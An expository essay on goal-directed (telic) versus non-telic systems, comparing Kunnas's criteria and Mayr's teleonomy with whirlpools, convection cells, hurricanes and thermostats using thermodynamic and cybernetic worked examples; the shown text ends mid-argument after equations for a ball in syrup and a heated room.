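# Telic and Non-Telic Systems: How Goal-Directed Systems Differ from Whirlpools, Hurricanes and Other Products of Energy Flow

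## The distinction and the terms it needs

A telic system is a physical system that contains a specification of a goal and acts to achieve it. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or purpose. Elias Kunnas uses it in this sense, while older writers, mostly biologists and philosophers, used "goal-directed" or "teleonomic" to mean roughly the same thing. A non-telic system has no part that specifies a goal, and only physical forces and differences in energy determine its behaviour. Thermostats and bacteria usually count as telic, and rivers and hurricanes as non-telic, although a hurricane keeps its shape for days and can look at least as organised as a bacterium.

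In *Telic Systems*, an undated essay, Kunnas explains the difference by comparing how a river and a thermostat respond to disturbance. If a boulder falls into the river, the water takes whatever path the slope now allows. When an open window cools a heated room below the thermostat's setting, the thermostat switches on the furnace until the room is warm again. Kunnas grants that a river often returns to its old channel after a flood, and groups this with a pendulum coming to rest. The water goes back because the old channel is still the lowest route, and nothing in the river holds a record of the former course to compare with the present one. Whether a system is telic therefore depends on how it returns after a disturbance, not just on whether it does.

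### Energy, equilibrium and order

Water running downhill and heat leaking out of a window both follow an energy gradient, a difference in height, temperature, pressure, voltage or chemical potential that can drive a flow. (Chemical potential is, loosely, how strongly a substance tends to react or spread.) These flows reduce the differences that drive them. Once no differences remain, the system is at equilibrium and stays that way unless something outside disturbs it. A red-hot piece of iron on a bench, for example, cools until it matches the temperature of the air around it. A river doesn't reach equilibrium because sunlight keeps lifting water back into the hills.

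Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of particles and energy would look the same from outside. Heat has far more ways to spread through the iron and the air together than to stay in the iron, so the cooled state has the higher entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings does not fall, or, more exactly, a noticeable fall is so improbable that nobody will ever see one. When a body at absolute temperature *T* takes in a small amount of heat *Q*, its entropy rises by *Q*/*T*; when it gives up that heat, its entropy falls by the same amount. Suppose 900 joules pass from iron at 900 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin. The iron loses 1 joule per kelvin of entropy, the room gains 3, and the total rises by 2. The reverse transfer would lower the total by 2, which is why cold iron never draws heat from a room and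 starts to glow.

The second law restricts only total entropy, so one part of the world can become more orderly as long as entropy rises at least as much elsewhere. This happens when a puddle freezes on a cold night. Each gram of water gives off about 334 joules as it freezes at 273 kelvin, and its entropy drops by about 1.22 joules per kelvin as the molecules lock into a crystal. If the air is at 263 kelvin, the same heat raises the air's entropy by about 1.27 joules per kelvin. A cell does something similar for as long as it lives. It takes in food and builds proteins, and the heat and waste it sheds raise the entropy outside by more than the building lowers it inside. Hurricanes also keep their order this way. Physicists class them as dissipative structures, patterns that last only while energy or matter flows through them. Order can therefore arise without a goal, as it does in ice, and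 thermodynamics alone cannot distinguish a cell from a hurricane.

### How biologists drew the line

Biologists wanted to talk about goals without making the future a cause of the present. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the problem for three decades, gives the example in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992) of saying that a turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs. Taken literally, this explains the swim by eggs that she has not yet laid. According to *The Teleological Program* (Vitale, 2021), this apparent reversal of cause and effect is still an embarrassment to biology. Some earlier thinkers had appealed to a special force of life, such as Hans Driesch's "entelechy" or Henri Bergson's "élan vital", but in Mayr's view this only replaced one unknown with another. The cautious alternative was to write that the turtle came ashore and laid her eggs. That wording drops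 the question of why turtles come ashore, and Mayr thought that giving up such questions would close off a large area of research.

In 1958 the behavioural biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe the direction without treating the goal as a cause. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, points out that the social psychologist Floyd Allport had coined "teleonomy" in 1937 for much the same reason, though there is no sign that Pittendrigh knew. Pittendrigh took encouragement from engineers building target-seeking machines and from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. But he tied the term to organisation in general. On his account an army or a tidy room is end-directed too, because organisation is always relative to some end. Nahas objects that Pittendrigh never explains what about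 organisation makes a system end-directed. The criterion is also too loose to help much in deciding whether a hurricane is end-directed.

The French molecular biologist Jacques Monod made the term teleonomy famous in *Chance and Necessity* (1970), which treats it as one of three properties that set living things apart. *Monod's conception of chance* (Merlin, 2015) describes the other two as autonomous morphogenesis (an organism builds its own structure, with almost no instruction from outside) and invariant reproduction (it passes on the information for that structure unchanged). Monod thought all organisms have a single project, to pass this information to the next generation, and that whatever helps them survive or reproduce serves that project.

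Monod also argued that faithful copying had to come before the other properties, because natural selection can build up purposive structures only in something that already preserves chance changes. Keller (2015), in *Doing justice to allosteric regulation*, doubts this ordering because DNA does not replicate by itself and copying it accurately takes enzymes that proofread and repair, so some regulation must have existed before selection could start. This dependence of stored information on correction bears on whether a stored program or a correcting loop better identifies a telic system.

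Mayr chose the program. *Cause and Effect in Biology* (Mayr, 1961) had already described DNA as a program, though only a partly rigid one. A young cowbird raised in the nest of another species seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one, because it inherits the target itself. A gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire a target, and it follows the first moving object it meets after hatching.

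His fullest classification came in 1974. Junger (1993), in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, reproduces the main passages from a later reprint. Mayr divides processes that lead to an end into two kinds:

- *Teleomatic* processes reach their end state by physical law alone. A rock falls down a well and comes to rest at the bottom; a red-hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings. They stop when the potential runs out or when something gets in the way.
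- *Teleonomic* processes owe their direction to a program. Mayr's examples include migration, courtship, food-getting and the growth of an embryo.

The program explains goal-directed behavior without requiring the future to cause the present, because it is material and exists before the process starts. A warbler's flight south is caused by something already in the bird in August, not by the warm winter quarters it will reach. In the 1992 paper, Mayr adds that an endpoint is not necessarily a goal. A rainstorm ends in dry weather and night ends in day, but we wouldn't call either endpoint a goal.

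The word "teleonomy" was most popular in the 1960s and 1970s and then became less common, partly because its users meant different things by it. Pittendrigh applied it to anything organised, and Monod to whatever serves reproduction. Nahas notes that Francisco Ayala used "teleonomic systems" to mean systems that regulate themselves by negative feedback. Vitale quotes Mayr's complaint that Pittendrigh had never defined the term rigorously.

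The word also became less necessary. It lost support as the genetic program came to look like a doubtful metaphor. Hardly any biologist still defended a life force, and philosophers had found a way to say "in order to" that keeps causes before effects: birds have wings because wings let their ancestors fly and leave more offspring. Philosophers of biology then turned to "function", which working biologists use every day, as Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Some writers still use Mayr's division. MacNeill (2006) returned to it in *Teleological and Teleonomic* when a reader asked whether ant colonies and cities have purposes or only metaphorical ones.

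### Kunnas's five properties

"Telic" is a fresh attempt at the same line. It is one author's framework, which Kunnas publishes on his own website together with *Aliveness*, an 820-page book dated October 2025. He describes the book as a theoretical synthesis whose estimates still need empirical validation, and he offers the test for telic systems as a tool and not a theorem. Its attraction is that it lists conditions one can check, where Pittendrigh offered an impression of design. A telic system must have all five of these:

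- **A boundary:** some basis for telling the system from its surroundings.
- **A target specification:** a state that the system carries and corrects towards.
- **A detection channel:** a means of comparing the present state with the target.
- **A corrective actuator:** a means of acting to shrink the difference.
- **A viability condition:** if the system stays unable to correct, it degrades or breaks down.

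A bacterium is telic because it has a membrane, internal levels of salt and water that it maintains, receptors, a metabolism and a means of swimming, and it dies if a shock is too large for these mechanisms to handle. A tornado is not telic because it carries no specification and produces no error signal. Neither is a crystal, which is orderly but detects nothing. A central bank is telic, though the target it actually corrects towards may not be the one in its mandate. An academy that polices a language is also telic, though the language itself is not.

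Whether a system counts as telic depends on where one draws its boundary. Kunnas holds that a thermostat is telic only together with the room and the heating. The device on the wall has no temperature to measure by itself and no means of correcting it.

The definition is imprecise in places. It allows the target to be an "attractor", a state to which a system returns from many starting points, yet Kunnas insists elsewhere that a ball in a bowl has an attractor and is not telic. The distinction therefore depends entirely on the target being "carried" by the system, and he does not say exactly what that requires. The viability condition is also a poor fit for his favourite example, the thermostat. If the furnace fails, a thermostat can hang undamaged on the wall of a cold room for years. One can call the cold room a degraded system, but the loss matters mainly to whoever lives there.

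### A program or a loop

In the 1974 essay, Mayr treats feedback as secondary, arguing that it only makes the pursuit of a goal more precise. In his examples, the person who set the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who fires the torpedo determines which ship it targets. Kunnas treats the feedback loop as central, and for him, who set the thermostat doesn't affect whether the system counts as telic.

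The two criteria give the same result for bacteria and falling rocks, but different results for an ordinary wind-up clock. Okasha reports that Mayr wanted to count the clock's workings as goal-directed, understandably, since somebody arranged the gears in advance to produce a certain result. But when the clock runs slow, no part of it detects the error, so it fails Kunnas's test. A clock that checks its time against a radio signal and moves its own hands has both the program and the feedback loop.

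Mature ecosystems can produce the opposite disagreement. Kunnas conditionally counts them as goal-directed because feedbacks between their populations can regulate the whole ecosystem over long periods. They should fail Mayr's definition, because no genome or other code for an ecosystem exists before the ecosystem does. Mayr's definition seems to handle this case better, since even if rabbits and foxes keep each other's numbers within limits, it is hard to point to anything that stores a target number of rabbits.

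Against Mayr, the philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1977 that having a program is too weak a condition for goal-directedness. The knee reflex comes from an inherited program just as migration does, but Nagel did not think a kicking leg pursues a goal. He looked instead at behaviour, and asked whether a system reaches its end by different routes and despite disturbance. Okasha finds that this test fails too. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. Feedback alone does not explain how its behaviour can be directed at a stream that no longer exists, so something in the fish has to represent the stream.

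Okasha's tentative repair combines parts of both views. A goal-directed system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares the goal with its actual state, and changes the actual state to match. He is unsure that this covers every case, and he doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help a biologist understand how a salmon finds its stream. Perhaps people group such cases together only because each looks like somebody trying to do something. If that is even partly right, classifying each system simply as goal-directed or not would leave out most of what is interesting about it.

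### Three questions

It is more informative to ask separately about the features that Mayr and Kunnas bundle together.

1. **Does the system carry a specification of its end?** The way to find out is to change one part, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the system now works towards something different. Turn a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 17 and the same furnace in the same room settles at 17. The test needs some care, because digging a new channel also changes where a river goes. The riverbed, however, steers the water by pushing on it, while the dial pushes on nothing in the room and has its effect only through a comparison.

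2. **Does the system detect and correct departures from that end?** This is error correction, or negative feedback. The radio-controlled clock does it and the wind-up clock does not. Neither does the cooling iron: it loses heat faster the hotter it is, but no part of it registers how far it still has to go.

3. **Does the system depend on its own success to go on existing?** This is Kunnas's viability condition, taken apart from the other four. A bacterium that loses control of its salt and water dies, and its receptors and its genome go with it. The thermostat in the cold room still has its dial at 20.

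The answers to all three questions depend on what counts as the system, so its boundary must be set first. For a thermostat together with its room and furnace, the answer is yes to the first two questions and, on the most natural reading, no to the third. For the river, the answer to the first two is no. The river needs rain and a slope to keep existing, but it does not achieve either of them.

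## Whirlpools and hurricanes

The shape of a whirlpool or hurricane can last for days while the water or air in it is constantly replaced. The flow itself creates this shape, whereas a river returns to its old channel because the valley still slopes that way. The chemist Ilya Prigogine named such patterns "dissipative structures". According to the press release for his 1977 Nobel Prize, he chose the name to stress that they "only exist in conjunction with their environment".

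### A heated layer of fluid

The best-known example is a thin layer of liquid between two flat plates, with the lower plate warmer than the upper one. Liquid near the bottom expands and becomes lighter than the liquid above it, so it tends to rise. If the temperature difference is small, viscosity slows the rising liquid, and it cools to the temperature of its surroundings before it gets far. The layer stays still, and heat crosses it only by conduction.

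Whether the liquid moves depends on the Rayleigh number, which compares buoyancy with the two things that oppose it:

Ra = *g* α Δ*T* *d*³ / (ν κ)

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, α is how much the liquid expands per degree, Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the plates and *d* is the depth. The viscosity ν measures internal friction, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads by conduction. Between rigid plates, motion starts when Ra passes about 1,708. For water at room temperature in a layer 5 millimetres deep, that takes a temperature difference of about one degree. Because Ra is proportional to the cube of the depth, a layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of that difference.

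Above the threshold, small accidental movements grow instead of dying out. Prigogine calls this "order through fluctuation", and in *Order Through Fluctuation* he traces dissipative structures in general to fluctuations that an instability amplifies. The liquid settles into convection cells, which are rolls lying side by side, each about as wide as the layer is deep. Neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions. The direction in which a particular roll turns depends largely on how the motion happened to start, and the opposite direction would have been just as stable.

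If someone stirs the liquid while the plates keep their temperatures, the cells come back. If someone cuts the heat, the cells keep carrying warmth upwards, faster than conduction would, until the temperature difference is too small to overcome friction, which takes a few minutes at most in the 5-millimetre layer. Restoring the heat produces new rolls, but some may turn the other way because the still water retains no trace of the old pattern.

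### Water going down a drain

A drain whirlpool depends on a difference in height rather than temperature. It starts because water in a tub is rarely completely still. The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers describes a demonstration with a tray of water on a turntable and a pencil plugging a central hole. When the pencil is removed, the turning water moves towards the hole and speeds up, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. Its speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. Without friction, water circling at 3 millimetres per second 30 centimetres from the drain would reach 9 centimetres per second at a distance of 1 centimetre.

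Water moving in a circle needs a force towards the centre. The surface of a whirlpool dips in the middle, so the deeper water further out presses inwards and provides this force. Faster rotation makes the dip deeper.

Once the inward pressure balances the rotation, most of the water circles without moving closer to the drain. Andersen, Bohr and colleagues (2003), in *Anatomy of a Bathtub Vortex*, used coloured dye to trace how water still reaches the drain. They drained a rotating cylinder through a hole 2 millimetres across and pumped the water back in to keep the whirlpool steady. Nearly all of the outflow came along the bottom, in a layer about a millimetre thick. Friction with the floor slows the water there, so the pressure from outside can push it inwards. Much of this water then rose around the centre before turning and flowing down a narrow core at about a metre per second. At the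 highest steady rotation rate, the tip of the dip in the surface spun roughly 10,000 times a minute.

The website *Teleodynamics*, which presents the ideas of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, claims that self-organising processes "always exhaust the boundary conditions that make them possible". Its example is the whirlpool in a draining tub, which supposedly makes the water drain faster and so brings about its own end.

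Experiments with open tubs contradict this. When Andersen and colleagues raised the rotation rate from 6 to 18 turns a minute, the outflow fell by about an eighth, from 3.62 to 3.16 cubic centimetres per second. In *Bathtub vortex effect on Torricelli's law* (2023), Caquas, Pastur and colleagues let a rotating tank empty and found that rotation can drastically slow the draining. In the theoretical model in *The bath-plug vortex* (Forbes and Hocking, 1995), the outflow is greatest when the water does not circulate.

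The claim does hold for an upturned bottle, where air has to get in before water can get out. *The best way to empty a bottle of water*, a 2024 article from the engineering school ENSTA Paris, describes Aurore Caquas's experiments on this. Without rotation, bubbles entering through the neck keep interrupting the flow of water. A vortex opens a central passage for the air, so the bottle empties much faster. Above an optimal speed of rotation, the air takes up so much of the neck that the water slows again.

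A whirlpool in a bath tends to prolong the supply of water it depends on, while one in a bottle tends to shorten it. The difference comes from where the air enters, so it would be odd to conclude that only the bath whirlpool is trying to survive. An effect that happens to help a structure persist is therefore poor evidence that persistence is its goal.

### The hurricane as a heat engine

Hurricanes run on a difference between the tropical sea and the air above it. The two usually differ by less than one degree in temperature, but the air near the surface is not saturated with water vapour, so seawater can evaporate into it. Evaporation takes heat from the sea and stores it in the vapour. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, treats the storm as a Carnot engine: an idealised engine that takes in heat at one temperature, gives off heat at a lower one, and turns the largest possible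 share of the heat into work. Emanuel, Velez-Pardo and Cronin (2023), in *The Surprising Roles of Turbulence in Tropical Cyclone Physics*, describe its cycle in four stages:

1. Air spirals in over the sea towards the low pressure at the centre. It expands as the pressure drops, which would normally cool it, but heat from the sea keeps its temperature almost constant while evaporation loads it with vapour.
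2. The air rises through the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud around the calm eye. It goes on expanding and cools. The vapour condenses, and its stored heat warms the air.
3. At a height of 15 to 18 kilometres, where the temperature is usually below −70 °C, the air flows outwards. It loses heat by radiating it to space and by mixing with its surroundings.
4. Air sinks back towards the sea far from the centre, and the sinking compresses and warms it.

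Real storms constantly exchange air with their surroundings, so the same air does not complete the circuit. The closed cycle is an idealisation, but its energy estimates are approximately correct.

A hurricane draws its energy from the sea surface. Condensation only converts heat that the air already carries. Popular accounts often describe it as the source of the storm's power, which Emanuel (1991), in *The Theory of Hurricanes*, compares to explaining a lift by its falling counterweight and leaving out the motor. In typical tropical conditions, a hurricane can turn about a third of the energy it takes from the sea into wind.

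How fast energy enters a hurricane depends on the wind. Stronger wind evaporates more water, which supplies more heat, which strengthens the wind further. Emanuel identifies this positive feedback as the main mechanism by which hurricanes develop. The feedback needs something to start it, and forecasters find that hurricanes always grow out of an earlier disturbance, such as one of the waves of low pressure that drift from Africa over the Atlantic. In 1987 Richard Rotunno and Emanuel simulated the same atmosphere with three different starting vortices, and a vortex grew only if it was strong and compact enough.

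Hurricanes are also closely related to the convection cells that form between heated plates. Velez-Pardo and Cronin simulated convection in a slowly rotating layer of fluid, 16 times as wide as it was deep, and varied how heat passed through the top and bottom. With both boundaries at fixed temperatures, the fluid formed ordinary cells about as wide as the layer was deep. When the heat drawn from the floor increased with wind speed and no heat escaped through the top, broad vortices like tropical cyclones formed. Rotation and the right heat supply were enough to produce these vortices, even though the fluid contained no water vapour.

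### How strong the wind can get

Stronger wind brings a hurricane more heat, but the wind can't grow without limit because friction losses rise faster than the heat supply. Evaporation supplies heat roughly in proportion to the wind speed *V*, while the energy lost to friction at the surface grows with *V*³. Emanuel's formula for the greatest steady wind speed comes from setting the hurricane's power output as a heat engine equal to that loss.

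For each square metre of sea, and leaving out the density of air because it appears in every term, evaporation supplies *c* × *V* × Δ*k*. Here *c* is a coefficient for how easily heat passes from sea to air. Enthalpy is the heat content of a kilogram of air, including the heat stored in its vapour, and Δ*k* is the enthalpy the air would have if the sea had saturated it, minus the enthalpy it actually has. Friction dissipates *f* × *V*³, where *f* is a drag coefficient, and this energy also returns to the air as heat. The engine turns a fraction (*T*ₛ − *T*ₒ)/*T*ₛ of its heat into work, where *T*ₛ is the absolute temperature of the sea surface and *T*ₒ that of the outflow aloft. In a steady storm:

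*f* *V*³ = ((*T*ₛ − *T*ₒ)/*T*ₛ) × (*c* *V* Δ*k* + *f* *V*³)

Solving for the wind speed gives:

*V*² = (*c*/*f*) × ((*T*ₛ − *T*ₒ)/*T*ₒ) × Δ*k*

If the sea surface is at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and the outflow is at 200 kelvin, the temperature factor is 100/200, or 0.5. At 300 kelvin and normal pressure, saturated air holds about 21.7 grams of water vapour per kilogram. Air at 75 per cent humidity holds about 5.4 grams less, and evaporating that much water takes about 13,000 joules. With *c* and *f* equal, *V*² is 0.5 × 13,000, or 6,500, and *V* is about 81 metres per second, or 180 miles per hour.

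This is a realistic figure. *How strong can a hurricane get*, in Physics Today, reports that Hurricane Irma had sustained winds of 175 miles per hour in September 2017, when the theoretical maximum for its surroundings was 180. But the close match is partly luck, because the formula strictly needs the enthalpy difference at the ring of strongest wind, and the example uses the humidity and pressure of ordinary tropical air outside the storm. If the pressure at the ring were 930 millibars and the humidity 80 per cent, the difference would be about 11,500 joules and the limit 76 metres per second.

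The ratio of the two coefficients matters more. In other work, Emanuel inferred from simulations and observations that it lies between 0.75 and 1.5 in real hurricanes. That range would put the limit in the example between 70 and 99 metres per second. The effect of spray on heat exchange in extreme winds is poorly understood.

The formula is a good guide to the upper limit, and most storms stay below it. Other versions of the limit exist, and *An Evaluation of Hurricane Superintensity in Axisymmetric Numerical Models* (Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel, 2019) discusses simulated storms whose winds greatly exceed one of them. On a hot enough sea there may be no steady limit, because falling pressure at the centre lets the air take up more heat, which lowers the pressure further. Emanuel calls the resulting runaway storm a "hypercane".

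### What looks like a goal

The balance between heat and friction makes a hurricane look as if it had a preferred wind speed. In the worked example, at a wind speed of 60 metres per second, the engine produces about 50% more power than friction removes, so the wind should strengthen. At 100 metres per second, it produces about 25% less than friction removes, so the wind should weaken. (This applies a formula for steady storms to changing ones, but the direction of change is right.) The wind approaches 81 metres per second from both sides, much as a heated room approaches 20 degrees.

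The speed of 81 is an attractor, but the storm does not store it as a target. It is the speed at which two curves cross, and it changes whenever the sea or the upper air changes.

Recovery from damage is harder to dismiss as a sign of goal-directedness. Strong hurricanes often lose their eyewall and grow another. Thunderstorms farther from the center form a second ring, which intercepts the moist air flowing inward. Without that air, the inner ring breaks up and the storm's strongest winds weaken. The outer ring then contracts, and within a day or two the storm may be as strong as before. Someone watching on satellite images could easily mistake this for healing.

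The new eyewall, however, tends to be wider than the one it replaced, and the storm as a whole often ends up larger. The storm doesn't seem to have a proper size to return to. Emanuel reports that a hurricane's circulation can extend from 100 to 1,000 kilometres from the centre, and that size has no perceptible relation to intensity. Emanuel and colleagues' theory does not fix a size either. A new eyewall forms because the sea is still supplying heat and the air is still rotating, and those conditions would produce an eyewall whether or not there had been one before.

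A hurricane can also die, which a river arguably can't. Over land it loses the evaporation that powers it, friction usually increases, and the winds drop within hours. Cold water and dry air can also weaken it. In *Hurricanes: Tempests in a greenhouse* (2006), Emanuel notes that the wind stirs the sea and brings cold water to the surface, which is one of the main reasons most storms never reach their maximum strength. A storm that stays in one place cools the water beneath it more than one that keeps moving, but storms don't move in order to find warmer water. The surrounding winds carry them, and can carry them over cold water or land just as readily.

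### Are organisms more like storms than like machines?

Some researchers think that the resemblance between storms and living things goes deeper than appearance. Nathaniel Virgo, who studies the origin of life, has argued that both belong to a special class of dissipative structures. Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2014), in *Motility at the origin of life*, set out the argument. Members of the class have two properties:

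- They are *precarious*: if something disrupts the structure enough, the processes that maintain it stop. For an organism, this is death.
- They are *individuated*: they occupy a particular place, and their own processes keep them there as a distinct thing.

A hurricane can die, as it does over land, and it keeps itself localised, because the low pressure at its centre draws in the moist air that maintains the low pressure. Convection cells between plates seem to do neither, since they return after stirring and fill whatever space the plates provide.

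Emanuel's account of how storms begin helps explain the difference. Convection cells grow from the slightest disturbance, so a heated layer cannot go long without them, but a warm sea can go weeks without a hurricane. Ordinary scattered clouds and a full storm are both stable over the same water, and it takes a strong disturbance to turn the clouds into a storm. If something breaks up the storm, the ordinary clouds remain.

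Virgo's own examples are much smaller. In a simulated chemical mixture, one substance decays but also makes more of itself by consuming another, which the simulation keeps supplying. With some settings, the first substance gathers into spots. New molecules form near the centre of a spot, spread outwards and decay at the edge, so the spot keeps its shape while its material is replaced. If the researcher removes too much material near it, the spot disappears. Once formed, a spot can survive in conditions where none would have appeared, much as a hurricane can persist over a sea that would not have produced one unaided.

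*Towards an enactive origin of life* (Virgo, 2016) treats structures such as hurricanes and chemical spots as "model organisms", simple systems for studying features of life. This is a modest and reasonable use of the comparison. Froese and colleagues do not say that hurricanes or spots are alive, and they note the important difference that living things adaptively regulate how they maintain themselves. In most organisms, the mechanisms that control behaviour are also partly separate from the metabolism they serve, while a spot moves only as a side effect of the reactions that sustain it.

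In *Reconceptualizing the Organism* (2018), the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson argues that organisms are more like streams than machines. A car can stand in a garage for a year and then start, with the same parts in the same places. An organism continually replaces its material and cannot stop for long without ceasing to exist. Its form persists because activity maintains it, as in a stream or a whirlpool. *Living is information processing* (Farnsworth, Nelson and Gershenson, 2012) also uses the vortex as an example of a pattern that lasts while its molecules are replaced.

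The computer scientist Russ Abbott makes almost the same distinction between natural and artificial things. In *Emergence Explained*, he writes that natural systems such as hurricanes and organisms use some of the energy flowing through them to perpetuate themselves, while a machine's frame usually holds together whether or not energy flows through it.

Nicholson seems right about how organisms persist, but we can learn little about goals from their resemblance to streams in this respect. A thermostat is a machine by his standards, yet it has a dial that specifies a temperature. A hurricane has to keep running to exist and has nothing like a dial. Bacteria may turn out to resemble both, if they have to keep running to exist and also have something like a dial.

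Deacon's objection is that storms and whirlpools use up the conditions they need, whereas organisms work to preserve theirs. (His positive account of how ends arise involves several such processes that limit one another.) Convection cells do even out the temperature difference that drives them, and hurricanes do cool the sea, but such systems don't always use up the conditions they need. Convection cells between plates held at fixed temperatures can run indefinitely, and the whirlpool of Andersen and colleagues ran for as long as the pump did. Many hurricanes die because they drift over land, leaving plenty of warm sea behind, and the sun goes on reheating the tropics after they have gone.

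A narrower version of the objection still holds, and I think it is more useful. None of these structures adjusts its consumption to what is left. A whirlpool doesn't slow down to make the water last when the tub is nearly empty.

### Applying the three questions

A hurricane most resembles a telic system in that its continued existence depends on its own success. Its winds must keep evaporating seawater, or the heat supply fails and the winds die. "Success" may be the wrong word, since it assumes a goal, but the hurricane does depend on what its winds do, whereas a thermostat goes on existing even if its room stays cold. If this kind of dependence, or viability, were enough to make a system telic, hurricanes would have a stronger claim than thermostats.

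A hurricane does not detect and correct departures, although it contains a lot of feedback. Wind that exceeds the limit slows down because friction acts on it directly. No part of the storm registers the excess and sends a signal to another part that responds. The storm therefore has no separate detection system that could fail while the means of correction stayed intact, as happens in a heated room when someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and a working furnace.

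The remaining question is whether a hurricane has a specification, a part that could be changed to make the storm work towards something else. Warming the sea would change the wind speed that the storm approaches, but it would do so by adding the heat that drives the wind. A part of the storm itself would be a better candidate, and people have tried to change one. From 1962 to 1983 the US government's Project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to form a new, wider eyewall and so weaken the strongest winds. The project ended without showing that this worked, partly because untreated storms also replace their eyewalls. Even complete success would have weakened the storm without making it work towards something else.

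The pattern of a hurricane's winds can't serve as a separate specification of a goal, because it is also the state supposedly being specified. Farnsworth and colleagues come close to treating the whole pattern as the specification when they write that a vortex maintains just the information that its own maintenance requires. But changing the pattern immediately changes the storm, so the intervention test can't change the target while holding the actual state fixed. With a thermostat, someone can turn the dial while the room is still at its old temperature, and for a while the target and the actual state differ. Abbott observes that hurricanes contain no stable internal record of their design, as organisms do in their DNA. Without such a record, a storm contains nothing that could differ from its current state.

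## A ball in a bowl and a thermostat

A thermostat's setting can differ from the room's temperature, but this is hard to detect from the room's behaviour alone. A ball in a bowl also returns to the same place after every push, and philosophers spent decades trying to explain why only the room has a goal.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known modern account of goals in machines came out of wartime research. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build. The device had to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a short paper about purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

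Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, ignore what an object is made of. They consider only how outside events change it and how it changes its surroundings, and they divide behaviour in four steps:

- **Active or passive.** In active behaviour the object itself supplies the energy of its response. A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, because the energy it uses stays in the air around it.
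- **Purposeful or random.** Purposeful behaviour is behaviour that one can interpret as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event.
- **With or without feedback.** With feedback, the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for this, so it counts as purposeful behaviour without feedback.
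- **Predictive or not.** A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour "teleological" only if it is purposeful and controlled by negative feedback, in which a system's distance from its goal limits its output. An amplifier that adds part of its output to its input has positive feedback, which doesn't correct errors. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target meets the definition, but many machines do not. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition to reach, and a gun can be fired without a target.

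The account also led to a medical hypothesis. Suppose a machine overcorrects, making each correction two and a half times the error. An error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and the machine swings more and more widely around its target. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this. According to Nahas, Rosenblueth answered at once that people with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, often do. Such a patient has no obvious symptoms at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings harder as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The three proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

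A ball in a bowl is passive by their definition, since the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it up the side. That would exclude it from the purposeful class, but Nahas notes that in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass. A compass needle swings back to north after a knock much as the ball rolls back to the bottom. The requirement of feedback doesn't clearly exclude the ball either. On a purely behavioural definition, feedback is control by the remaining error, and the force on the ball always depends on its distance from the bottom.

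### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel tried to state the outward signs of a goal more exactly in a 1961 book and again in lectures in 1977. The philosopher Mark Bedau sets out Nagel's two criteria in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal.

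Nagel's main example is mammalian blood, which is about 90% water. In his simplified account, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and together they bring the concentration back towards 90%.

The ball passes both tests too. It reaches the bottom from any point on the sides, and it returns when something deflects it. Nagel nevertheless wanted a test that relied on behaviour. He argued that people reliably judge which processes have goals even though nobody can watch a genetic program at work, so they must be judging by something else. Okasha replies that this confuses how we tell that a process has a goal with what gives it one. A short calculation shows how much the two can differ.

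### Two systems, one curve

Put the ball in a bowl of very thick syrup. Near the bottom, gravity pulls it back with a force proportional to its distance from the lowest point. Drag is proportional to its speed and almost exactly balances that pull, so the speed is proportional to the distance:

d*x*/d*t* = −*c*(*x* − *x*₀)

Here *x* is the ball's position, *x*₀ is the lowest point, and *c* is larger for a steeper bowl or a thinner syrup.

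Now take a room that leaks heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside, with a heater whose output is proportional to the shortfall from the setting. (Many household thermostats just switch a furnace on and off, but the proportional kind is easier to calculate.) The temperature *T* obeys:

d*T*/d*t* = −*a*(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ) + *bk*(*T*ₛₑₜ − *T*)

The constant *a* measures the leak, *k* is the heater's output for each degree of shortfall, and *b* is how fast a unit of output warms the room. Let *a* be 0.1 per hour and *bk* 0.9 per hour, with 0 degrees outside and the dial at 20. The room stops changing when the leak equals the supply:

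0.1 × *T* = 0.9 × (20 − *T*)

This gives 18 degrees, at which the room loses 1.8 degrees an hour and gains 1.8. Collecting the terms in *T* turns the whole equation into:

d*T*/d*t* = −(*a* + *bk*)(*T* − 18) = −1 × (*T* − 18)

This is the ball's equation with different letters. If the lowest point of the bowl is 18 centimetres from its left edge, and the syrup is thick enough to make *c* equal to 1 per hour, the two solutions are:

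*x* = 18 + (*x*ₛₜₐᵣₜ − 18) *e*⁻ᵗ  and  *T* = 18 + (*T*ₛₜₐᵣₜ − 18) *e*⁻ᵗ

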